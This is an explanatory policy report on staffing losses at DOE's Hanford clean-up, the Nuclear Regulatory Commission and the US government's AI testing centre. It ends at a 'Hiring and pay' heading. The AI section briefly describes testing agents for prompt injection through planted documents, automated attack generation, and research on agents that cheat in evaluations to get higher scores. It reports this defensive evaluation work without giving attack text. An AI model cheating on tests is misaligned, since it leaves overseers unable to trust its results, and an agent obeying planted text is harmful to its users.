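Hanford produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for the American nuclear weapons programme. Its underground tanks hold 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, and the Energy Department spends nearly $3 billion a year on the clean-up. About 13,000 people work there, most of them for contractors and subcontractors.

A federal project director is the official who oversees a particular project. Qualifying for certain projects at Hanford may take a director up to ten years of training and experience. The site started 2026 two directors short. If it recruited two beginners that year, they might not be ready for the hardest projects until 2036. A wave of departures would do much more lasting damage among project directors than in the earlier example of an office with 100 posts, where staff took only two years to qualify.

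Ten years is the upper end of the range, and Hanford could fill a gap faster by promoting someone already partway through the process or bringing in a qualified director from another site. But a transfer leaves a vacancy at the other site, and promotion works only if Hanford has kept its trainees. The department dismissed Hanford staff who were still in their trial periods, some of which last three years. The 96 people who left Hanford also included some project directors, along with other engineers and scientists who might have become directors or trained them.

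Other jobs take less time to learn. Across the clean-up office, facility representatives need a year or more of training before they are fully qualified. At Hanford, the work is so technical that colleagues may still regard someone as a new hire after two to five years.

To keep projects going, the department has hired support contractors and moved some tasks to the companies that run the sites. This is sensible for routine paperwork, but riskier when the task involves judging a site contractor's work, because the contractor then has some control over the information federal staff use to oversee it.

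The Energy Department aimed to add 22 federal employees at Hanford in fiscal 2026. By the end of that year, 38 of the existing staff would be eligible to retire. Most of them may well stay, but the site could meet its hiring goal and still end the year with fewer people.

The clean-up office had 856 staff across all sites and planned to hire about 174 more in fiscal 2026. If nobody left, it would have 1,030 staff, 19% fewer than in 2023. At the 2023 attrition rate, about 90 of the 856 would leave during the year, bringing the total closer to 940. Some of the recruits will come from elsewhere in the Energy Department and may already know part of the work, but their old offices will have to replace them.

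The office is also reconsidering how many people it needs. Nuclear Newswire's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026) reports a proposed staffing level of 950, down from an earlier estimate of 1,515. A lower figure could be right if the office has found duplicated jobs or a better way to organise its oversight. But officials told GAO in March 2026 that they did not plan to change the scope of the work to match the number of staff. With 856 people already employed, the lower target would reduce the vacancy rate from 45% to about 10% without any hiring. GAO still wants the office to carry out the ten recommendations it made in 2024, including a forward-looking workforce plan, all of which remained open in March 2026.

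## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with fewer staff and more applications

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost about 12% of its staff in fiscal 2025, close to the rate at the nuclear weapons agency. NRC specialists oversee private companies instead of government contractors, licensing the country's commercial reactors and inspecting them once they run. The agency has to recover as much of its budget as it can through fees on those companies, so keeping more reviewers than it needs costs the industry money. Having too few can delay new reactors or leave faults in them undetected.

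### From 4,000 employees to fewer than 2,500

The NRC last prepared for a wave of applications almost 20 years ago. In January 2007 GAO reported that the agency expected at least 20 applications for 29 new reactors, starting that October. About a third of its staff with mission-critical skills would be eligible to retire by 2010. The NRC hired heavily and had about 4,000 employees between 2010 and 2013, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Then most of the expected work never came. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017) names the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan as one cause. By 2017 the staff had fallen by about 600, nearly to its level before the build-up.

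This episode is a good argument against hiring based on a forecast. A large staff did not guarantee quick decisions either. The NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to a commentary on the website Freedom Bunker. But the agency can't wait for applications before it recruits. Its apprenticeship for entry-level engineers and scientists lasts 18 months, longer than the 14-month review after which it recently approved construction of a new reactor.

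In 2017 GAO recommended that the NRC set goals for the size and skills of its workforce beyond the two-year budget cycle, and that it systematically track its employees' skills. The NRC generally agreed. In a 2023 audit, GAO also made a recommendation on hiring and keeping the people needed to license advanced reactors. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO had given priority in May 2025, though some of these concern other subjects, such as the security of radioactive materials.

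Meanwhile the staff kept shrinking, to 2,957 in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures Freedom Bunker takes from GAO's latest audit. The staff fell by about a thousand over more than a decade, or 2% to 3% a year, and then by another 480 in the last two years, or about 8% a year.

### Advantages in pay and hiring

The NRC is an excepted-service agency with its own pay scale, so it has more freedom in hiring and pay than most agencies, but less than it seems. Its pay stops at the General Schedule's ceiling. An audit by the NRC's inspector general found that hiring took eight steps and 148 days on average, FEDweek reported. In May 2026 a personnel official, Kirk Foggie, told the commissioners that the average was down to 53 days, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). That looks like a big improvement, but the two averages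 may not cover the same steps. Foggie also said that excepted-service status bars the NRC from the shared lists of candidates that other agencies use.

In its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities*, the NRC Office of the Inspector General thought the agency was good at keeping people with critical skills, and credited measures such as flexible schedules and salary advancement. But a third of the staff was already eligible to retire, twice the government-wide average. The office also recommended tighter checks on the data in one of the agency's tracking systems.

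In July 2024 Congress gave the NRC three more powers in the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up deployment of new reactors. The agency can hire some people directly, pay them on more flexible terms, and award bonuses for joining or for good performance. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit published on 28 September 2026, found that in two years the NRC had used only the bonus power, giving 18 employees performance bonuses totalling $335,000. The bonuses averaged about $18,600, enough to matter to each recipient, but 18 awards are far too few to affect attrition across the agency.

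At the May briefing, NRC officials said they were already advertising some jobs with direct-hire authority. The agency may have been using a different legal power, or the advertisements may not yet have led to hires under the Act. Officials told GAO that they had held back partly because the agency was reorganising and partly because they first wanted to assess which skills it needed. According to Freedom Bunker, they also said that targeted raises would be hard to justify without raising pay for whole job categories, and that this would probably mean higher fees for applicants, including the companies that complain about slow reviews.

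Some of those companies also hire the reviewers away. Half the outside organisations and people GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff, and investors put $4.6 billion into American nuclear start-ups in 2026, according to the commentary. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in June that "they're paying them far more than the federal government pays".

### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

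The ADVANCE Act also gave the NRC more to do. The agency has to streamline licensing, reduce regulatory costs, write strategies and guidance for very small reactors, and charge developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly fee from fiscal 2026. It also has to recruit a group of apprentices every year instead of every other year. In December 2024 the NRC sent Congress a report on strengthening its workforce under the Act.

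President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. Its main requirements appear in NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025):

- The NRC must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and cap its hourly fees in a way that enforces them.
- It must revise its regulations and issue the final versions within 18 months, by late November 2026.
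- It must reorganise and reduce its staff, although the order accepts that some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, may need to grow.
- It must cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that independently reviews reactor safety, to the minimum that the law allows.

The cut to the advisory committee could matter more than its size suggests. If less experienced employees do the first review, a second opinion from specialists who don't report to the same managers becomes more useful.

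The order adds work in the short run, often for the same people who review applications, because they know the old rules well enough to rewrite them. An earlier order, from February 2025, also made independent agencies' rules subject to White House review. The NRC also has unusual licensing work from three closed plants that may restart: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It received its first request to restart a closed plant in 2023.

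Administrative work also grew. Jennifer Golder, the chief human capital officer, told the commissioners that in fiscal 2025 the agency had implemented 15 orders and memoranda on personnel matters and delivered 130 reports, all on time. Personnel staff did most of this work, but supervisors in the technical offices also had to learn a new rating system and hold quarterly reviews.

### The June 2026 reorganisation

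The NRC's new structure took effect on 15 June 2026. It has new offices for advanced reactors and for inspection, and regional staff now report to headquarters. Golder said the purpose was to speed up decisions, remove layers of management and match technical expertise more closely to the work.

Central control could make inspections more consistent and let the NRC send scarce specialists to whichever plants need them. But an inspector's manager may now know less about the plant. Staff in a separate office for advanced reactors can build up experience with unfamiliar designs, but the few experts in subjects such as earthquakes or metal fatigue may have to serve both that office and the one for existing plants.

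Some of the smaller moves seem likely to help. The apprenticeship, the technical training centre and the knowledge management team moved from the personnel office to the research office, where they will be closer to the specialists whose knowledge they are supposed to pass on. The information office brought data analysts from around the agency into one branch, which places them in programme offices, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

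GAO's key practices put workforce planning before realignment, but the NRC reorganised in June, and its workforce planning tool, after several delays, was not due until the last three months of 2026. In April 2025 the agency had told GAO that it would finish the planning work by September 2026. The executive order left the commissioners little choice about reorganising, and Golder described careful preparation for moving staff. But the agency had to place people without the full inventory of skills that the tool should provide.

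Golder said that two years earlier the NRC could not tell, overall, who had completed any particular technical qualification programme. It has now gathered the records of more than 80 programmes in one place, and staff who need the same training for two qualifications do it only once. Employees can also skip some courses by passing an exam. They have passed or attempted nearly 7,000 of these "test-outs" from refresher courses. Each pass saves about half an hour, so the total saving is at most 3,500 hours, or roughly what two people work in a year. That is worthwhile, but tiny compared with the loss of several hundred people.

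### Who left

GAO found that the NRC lost about 500 employees on net between July 2024 and June 2026, most through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker, citing the full audit, reports that about 740 people left and 270 joined. Attrition rose from 7.6% in fiscal 2024 to 12.4% in fiscal 2025. Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the NRC dismissed only four people.

The numbers support the commentary's conclusion that this was not a purge. But government policy may still have led some staff to leave voluntarily. The government was offering them deferred resignation, calling them back to the office and telling the NRC to shrink. GAO's figures don't show how many would have retired anyway.

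According to the agency's own figures, 510 permanent employees left from January 2025 to 19 April 2026, excluding the inspector general's office. About 340 of them retired. The 510 also include 112 people who took deferred resignation. Only 59 permanent employees joined, so almost nine people left for each new arrival. OPM lifted the hiring freeze for the NRC in January 2026.

Golder said that many of those who left had long service and deep knowledge, and that a wave of senior leaders had retired or gone to industry, creating "a knowledge vacuum". Participant lists from the NRC briefing and from NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025), held 11 months earlier, confirm the turnover at the top. Between the two briefings, the agency changed its chairman, general counsel and executive director for operations, the most senior career official. The new executive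 director, Mike King, has 35 years of federal service, including time in the Navy, so a change of leader need not mean a loss of experience.

There is much less evidence on which technical skills the NRC lost. GAO found that the departures affected various positions. Golder's figures group people by how they left, so they can't show whether the NRC lost proportionally more experts in, for example, reactor fuel than in fire protection. Bradley Crowell, the commissioner most worried about the losses, said they included "many senior executives and subject matter experts", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He is well placed to know, but he did not say which subjects.

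More retirements are likely. If a third of the roughly 2,950 employees were eligible to retire at the start, that was about 980 people. Subtracting the 340 who retired leaves about 640, or about a quarter of the present staff, not counting anyone who has become eligible since. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different dates.

By spring 2026 new hires outnumbered departures again, so the headcount may have stopped falling. But the replacements are mostly at the start of their careers. In late April, 56 more permanent staff were due to join the NRC, including 30 apprentices. The three earlier groups of apprentices produced 71 graduates in total. The apprentices who began in July 2026 will finish around the end of 2027 and will need supervision until then.

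### Crowell's warning and Nieh's reply

The disagreement became public at a Senate hearing on 13 May 2026. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported that Crowell called the losses "an unsustainable dynamic" and said interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people. He exaggerated about the interns, but the apprentices make up more than half of the 56 recruits. He also warned that remaining staff would eventually be asked "to do more than they have ability".

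Nieh thinks the NRC should change the work before it adds people. He told the Senate that measures under the ADVANCE Act had saved the work of about 30 full-time posts in licensing and 40 in oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, said the agency was redesigning its licensing rather than just trying to do the old work faster with fewer people. Officials told GAO that efficiency measures might eventually reduce staffing needs by about 300 full-time posts, more than half of the net loss of staff.

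The results so far support Nieh. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. It also completed its fastest ever license renewal allowing a reactor to run beyond 60 years, according to a hearing transcript from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). That review took little more than half the time and money that was normal two years earlier.

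Crowell accepts that the agency has met aggressive targets, but says it did so while handling applications more or less one at a time. He worries about 2027 and later, when several companies may submit different technologies at once. If redesigned reviews take half as many hours but the NRC has three times as many applications, it still needs 50% more reviewers. Staffing needs are harder to calculate for rare specialisms, because a reviewer who knows water-cooled reactors can't immediately take over the analysis of a reactor cooled by molten salt.

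GAO said it was too soon to assess whether streamlining had made up for the departures. As Freedom Bunker notes, GAO also did not estimate how many applications are coming, how long each would take under the new rules or how many qualified reviewers the NRC would need. Without those estimates, Nieh could be right about the work the NRC has now and Crowell about the work it expects.

Most of the NRC officials and outsiders GAO interviewed said they were not concerned about NRC's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. Their answers are useful evidence because many of them deal with NRC reviewers directly. But the NRC officials were judging their own agency, and companies seeking licences would notice a slow review much sooner than a shallow one. The interviewees were also unsure whether the ADVANCE Act powers would be enough to solve the staffing problems, and GAO reported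 growing concern about the workforce's stability.

The inspector general's list of the NRC's five main challenges for fiscal 2026 omits staffing, but it includes two that depend on expert staff: reforming the rules without weakening the agency's integrity, and licensing new designs while still overseeing the existing plants. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the inspector general saw no staffing problem.

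The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut the NRC's funding by 8.1% and its workforce by 196 full-time posts, or 7%. Those figures imply about 2,600 funded posts, probably more than the number of people the NRC employed in June 2026, although rounding could change that comparison. The cut may therefore remove mainly vacant posts. It would let the NRC rebuild some of its staff but would make it hard to return to its 2024 size.

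### What a fast review can show

The BWRX-300 permit is good evidence that the NRC can still finish a major review quickly, but much weaker evidence of the review's quality, because a review can finish early for several reasons.

| Possible reason for a faster review | Effect on safety | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The company submitted a better application | None, or an improvement | Fewer requests for missing information |
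| The NRC stopped duplicating checks | Little or none | A second team repeats the review and finds nothing important |
| The NRC assigned more reviewers | None for this reactor, but other work may wait | Staff hours per application and the length of the queue |
| Reviewers asked fewer difficult questions | Harmful | A second team finds faults that the first one missed |

All four could be true of the same review. The first is quite plausible, because companies that hire former NRC staff have people who know what reviewers will ask. Such hiring would speed up licensing but also weaken the NRC.

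Freedom Bunker credits the NRC with finishing 22 months faster because the agency once estimated 36 months for the same permit, when it had more staff. But an estimate can be far too cautious. Comparing the hours reviewers spent on similar applications before and after the changes would be a better measure of efficiency. To check quality, the NRC could ask experienced specialists to repeat a random sample of reviews without seeing the first team's conclusions.

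The company needs an operating licence as well as a construction permit before it can run the reactor, so NRC staff will have another chance to find mistakes. By then, however, the company will have built much of the plant, and a design change will cost far more than it would have before construction.

Faster licensing can require more expertise in some places. In October 2026, the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The agency called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since Executive Order 14300, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. There is little reason to repeat an experiment if the Energy Department has already tested a fuel properly, but a reviewer has to judge whether the test matches the temperatures,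 pressures and operating life of the commercial reactor.

Nieh told senators that there would be no rubber-stamping, though he did not directly explain how the NRC would check the other departments' data. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy were among those who objected to the rule. Some opponents feared that classified data would limit civilian oversight, and others feared that safety standards would fall. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and added a clause confirming that safety standards were unchanged. It still needs enough qualified staff to carry out those reviews.

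### How long a loss of expertise could stay hidden

Lost expertise would probably show first in missed deadlines and exhausted staff, which could appear within a year or two of several applications arriving together. Weak reviews would take longer to show. Inspectors might find a design fault that reviewers missed during construction, or the company might find it when testing the finished reactor, several years after the permit. A fault that matters only in a severe earthquake or a long power cut could stay hidden for decades.

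Serious accidents are so rare that accident statistics are little help in judging oversight. Suppose that 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. The chance of a decade with no such accident is then about 90%. If poor oversight doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 82%, so a decade without a serious accident would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

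Inspections can reveal problems much sooner, but the NRC has proposed cutting its total annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document described in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). The proposal would not affect the resident inspectors, usually two at each plant. The American industry has a strong safety record and its own internal safety group, so some inspections may well duplicate work that plants already do. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

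Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the danger to Japan before Fukushima, where the government and the plant's operator colluded for years, including through self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. The comparison is more relevant to the NRC's independence than to its expertise, since an expert regulator can still be too close to the industry.

Fewer inspection hours would also make the NRC's statistics harder to interpret. If inspectors report fewer faults after the cut, the plants may have become safer, or the inspectors may have had less time to look. The NRC could distinguish these explanations by tracking faults found per inspection hour and keeping full inspections at a random selection of plants. It would have to choose those plants before the cut, while the earlier level of inspection is still in place for comparison.

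## The US government's AI testing centre

The government's main civilian testers of advanced AI models work in a small centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. They see unreleased models only because companies agree to share them. Developers need no federal licence to release a model, whereas a company needs the NRC's permission to build and run a reactor. The centre has had three names since 2023, and it had three heads between April and July 2026.

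### Names, mission and reporting line

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under an executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump revoked Biden's AI orders in his first week back in office but left the institute open. With the order revoked and no law establishing it, the institute's survival depended on whether the administration wanted to keep it.

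In late May 2025 officials planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

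The centre's third name follows from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). By the next day, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order applies only to non-statutory documents and, for now, defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

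| Date | Name | Mission | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks | Within NIST |
| June 2025 | CAISI | More emphasis on security, foreign models and helping industry | No change |
| About April 2026 | No change | No change | Lutnick reportedly invites two White House officials to co-manage the centre |
| June 2026 | No change | White House officials halt public assessments | No formal change |
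| September 2026 | CAISSI | Almost no change | NIST describes it as directly under the NIST director |
| October–November 2026 | No change | No change | Officials reportedly asked to answer informally to a White House office |

The centre's emphasis changed when it was renamed in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for dangerous capabilities, but told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also added work on foreign models, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and asked the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A specialist in biological weapons could have carried on much as before, but people who had joined to study broader harms may have had less reason to stay.

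The 2026 renaming changed very little. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre may also have reported directly to NIST's director before the renaming, since an earlier job advertisement gave the Office of the Director as the employer's address.

### The missing headcount

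NIST's mission page for the centre gives no headcount, and the centre's careers page describes the teams only as small. There appears to be no official series of staff numbers for any period since 2023, so outsiders can't calculate an attrition rate as GAO did for the State Department and the NRC. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures from the centre but gives no number.

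NIST's own staff losses in 2025 are similarly hard to trace. Slides from NIST (2025) show that at least six senior posts had acting heads that June, including chief financial officer, chief counsel and director of the standards coordination office. A small unit relies on people in such posts to approve its contracts, its legal agreements with companies and much of its hiring. But an acting title doesn't show why the previous holder left, and the slides don't show how many scientists also left or whether any had worked on AI testing.

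### Seventeen tasks

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a month and a half after the first renaming. It recommends more than 90 federal actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). The centre received 17 of these tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* sorts them into six fields:

- research on the security of AI systems
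- national security evaluations
- analysis of global competition in AI
- the science of measuring what models can do
- coordination between federal agencies
- voluntary standards.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger centre, points out that the plan's wording is advisory. The centre could therefore skip a task without breaking the law. The tasks vary enough that a team hired for one can't easily do another. Checking whether a Chinese model repeats the Chinese government's talking points has little in common with writing security standards for data centres, and neither skill helps much in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

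Testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, is especially laborious. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic AI-generated documents to test whether attackers could hijack an agent through text planted in a file or email. It also built a system that generates attacks and improves the most effective ones, which shows how much effort an attacker would need. Fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts.

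The result of a test can also be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss serious mistakes made along the way. CAISI staff have published research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get higher scores. Someone has to review each step the agent took, and the Institute for Progress says this can mean reading hundreds of pages for a single evaluation. Other AI models can do much of that reading, but a person still has to judge whether a strange result reflects the model or a badly designed test.

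The centre's staff can do more by working with other agencies and AI companies. In March 2026 the centre chaired a taskforce on national security risks whose members included the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence. Its agreements with leading AI companies give it access to models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that its testers may try to break the safeguards. Companies can withdraw, so the value of these agreements depends partly on whether the companies trust the centre's staff, and newly hired testers don't automatically have that trust.

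### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI models. It creates a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and any model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to these models under a voluntary framework. Nothing in the order may be read as a basis for compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

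The order assigns the benchmarking to the treasury secretary, the head of the NSA and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director also decides when developers and researchers may see the results, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House. In March the NSA and CISA were both members of the taskforce that CAISI chaired, but three months later they, rather than CAISI, had a leading role in a closely related task.

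Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A national security memorandum from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

It makes sense to involve the NSA because its staff know a lot about hacking and can compare a model's abilities with those of real adversaries. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep its role, also praised the NSA's expertise. But the order's benchmarks cover cyberattacks, while CAISI also tests for chemical and biological dangers. If two government teams tested the same models for the same abilities, they would also have to recruit from the same small group of people.

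The centre still has a role in the new framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Without the text, it is hard to tell which tests the centre's staff now perform and which have gone to the NSA.

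Another body, the Super Intelligence Force, joined in October. It is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards. The centre already works on all three. The force could recommend giving the centre a bigger role or moving its work elsewhere, which makes this an awkward time for a specialist to accept a job at the centre.

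### A $10 million appropriation and a $15 million budget

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The Institute for Progress gives the operating budget as $15 million, which equals the appropriation plus half the loan.

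The loan predates both the Action Plan and the name CAISI, and its stated purpose was narrower than the centre's present mission. It covered a period that ended on 30 September 2026. The Associated Press put the allocation at $10 million a year that November, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. So unless it has received new money, the centre has about a third less to spend than last year.

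FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the appropriation had also been $10 million in each of the two previous years. Funding stayed flat over three years in which the centre took on the 17 tasks and the models became much more capable.

The Institute for Progress estimated that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and that one able to do all its Action Plan work would need $84 million. Of the larger sum, $52 million would pay for the specialist work itself:

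| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and contact with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing expertise into government | $3.5 million |

The rest covers managers, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. The think tank consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, who know what the work costs but may also gain from more government testing.

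Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, gave a similar figure, telling a House hearing in July that it would probably need "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed an amendment for that amount in June but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the exact need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the hearing that more resources would help.

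The think tank's cost model can also be used to roughly estimate how many people each budget could support. It assumes $350,000 per employee including benefits and overheads, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 18% for contracts and computing, for a total of about $454,000 per employee.

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Employees it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
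| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, all Action Plan tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the need | 220 |

The centre's actual headcount could be higher than these figures if it hired juniors or borrowed staff whom other organisations pay, and lower if it spent heavily on computing. But the first two rows give some idea of the scale. With 33 people and six teams, the average team has five or six members, including any managers and lawyers. With 22 people, it has fewer than four. On teams that small, one resignation could remove the only person who knows how a particular test works.

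The president's request is a substantial increase. It includes an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which made officials more concerned about AI-driven cyberattacks.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. Within days the White House asked him to resign. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the administration removed him because of its feud with the company.

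A director who recently worked for a company whose models the centre tests has a potential conflict of interest. The usual remedies are financial disclosure and keeping the person out of decisions about the former employer. Excluding everyone with that background would rule out many of the people who understand the newest models best. It isn't clear that the White House meant to set a general rule, since the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular. But an engineer at any AI company who was thinking of joining the government could reasonably worry that a similar feud with their company would count against them.

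Chris Fall took over later that month. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), but his career had not centred on AI models. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was leaving after three months. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the job was temporary, so his departure is weaker evidence of trouble than Burns's.

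Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported in November that the post was still vacant. An acting head can keep tests running, but Raman also manages all of NIST. He is probably less able than a permanent director to promise recruits what the centre will be doing in two years, or to resist when other parts of the government want its work.

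### The halt in publishing

The centre used to publish some of its findings. It released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and it issued draft guidelines on how to run evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that in early June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the new executive order. It also reported that White House officials had told the centre to take down a May announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and that testing continued internally. The report prompted Budd to write to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish where possible.

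The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a summary of the centre's tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that it was probably the most capable model of its kind at release, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The centre finished the 21-page report 22 days after the model came out, which is good evidence that it still had capable testers in July, during its second change of leadership.

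In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described publication as halted. The GLM-5.2 assessment may have been an exception because it concerned a Chinese model, so releasing it revealed nothing about an American company's unreleased product.

Secrecy has some justification. A detailed account of which models are best at breaking into networks could help criminals choose one, and companies may share more with testers who keep quiet. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in work they never see. The halt may also make recruitment harder. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed papers for publication among the team's output in its description of a research post. The chance to publish is part of what makes such a post attractive to a scientist who might later want a university job.

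### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information, a news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official told the site that about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment on the report. In November two former officials told Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These reports do not name the three officials or confirm that they have moved.

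Critics think the centre is losing its independence, and told Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The publishing halt supports the concern about independence, because Cairncross was among those who ordered it and would now supervise some of the staff.

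Others see a chance for the centre to gain influence. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. The centre has no power to stop a release, so it depends on persuading others, and its test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them. Being closer to decision-makers might also bring funding, since Kratsios has told Congress the centre needs more.

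Both readings could turn out to be right. Unlike the Pentagon's testing office, the centre never had a legal right to report directly to Congress, so it had less independence to lose. But publication was the main way outsiders could check its work. The White House could keep much of the benefit of closer contact and answer some of the criticism by letting staff publish unclassified results on a fixed schedule, including results unfavourable to American companies.

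The move would also affect the testing. The three people are among the centre's most senior employees, and make up roughly a tenth of its staff if it has between 22 and 33 employees. The government would still have their advice, but unless the centre filled the three posts quickly, the staff who run the tests would have less expert guidance, especially with no permanent director.

OpenAI has supported the centre in the arguments over its future. It asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's testing as sophisticated. OpenAI deals directly with the centre's testers and can judge their skill, but it would also have reason to prefer CAISI to the NSA, because CAISI is a familiar civilian partner with no power to delay a release.

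### Hiring and pay

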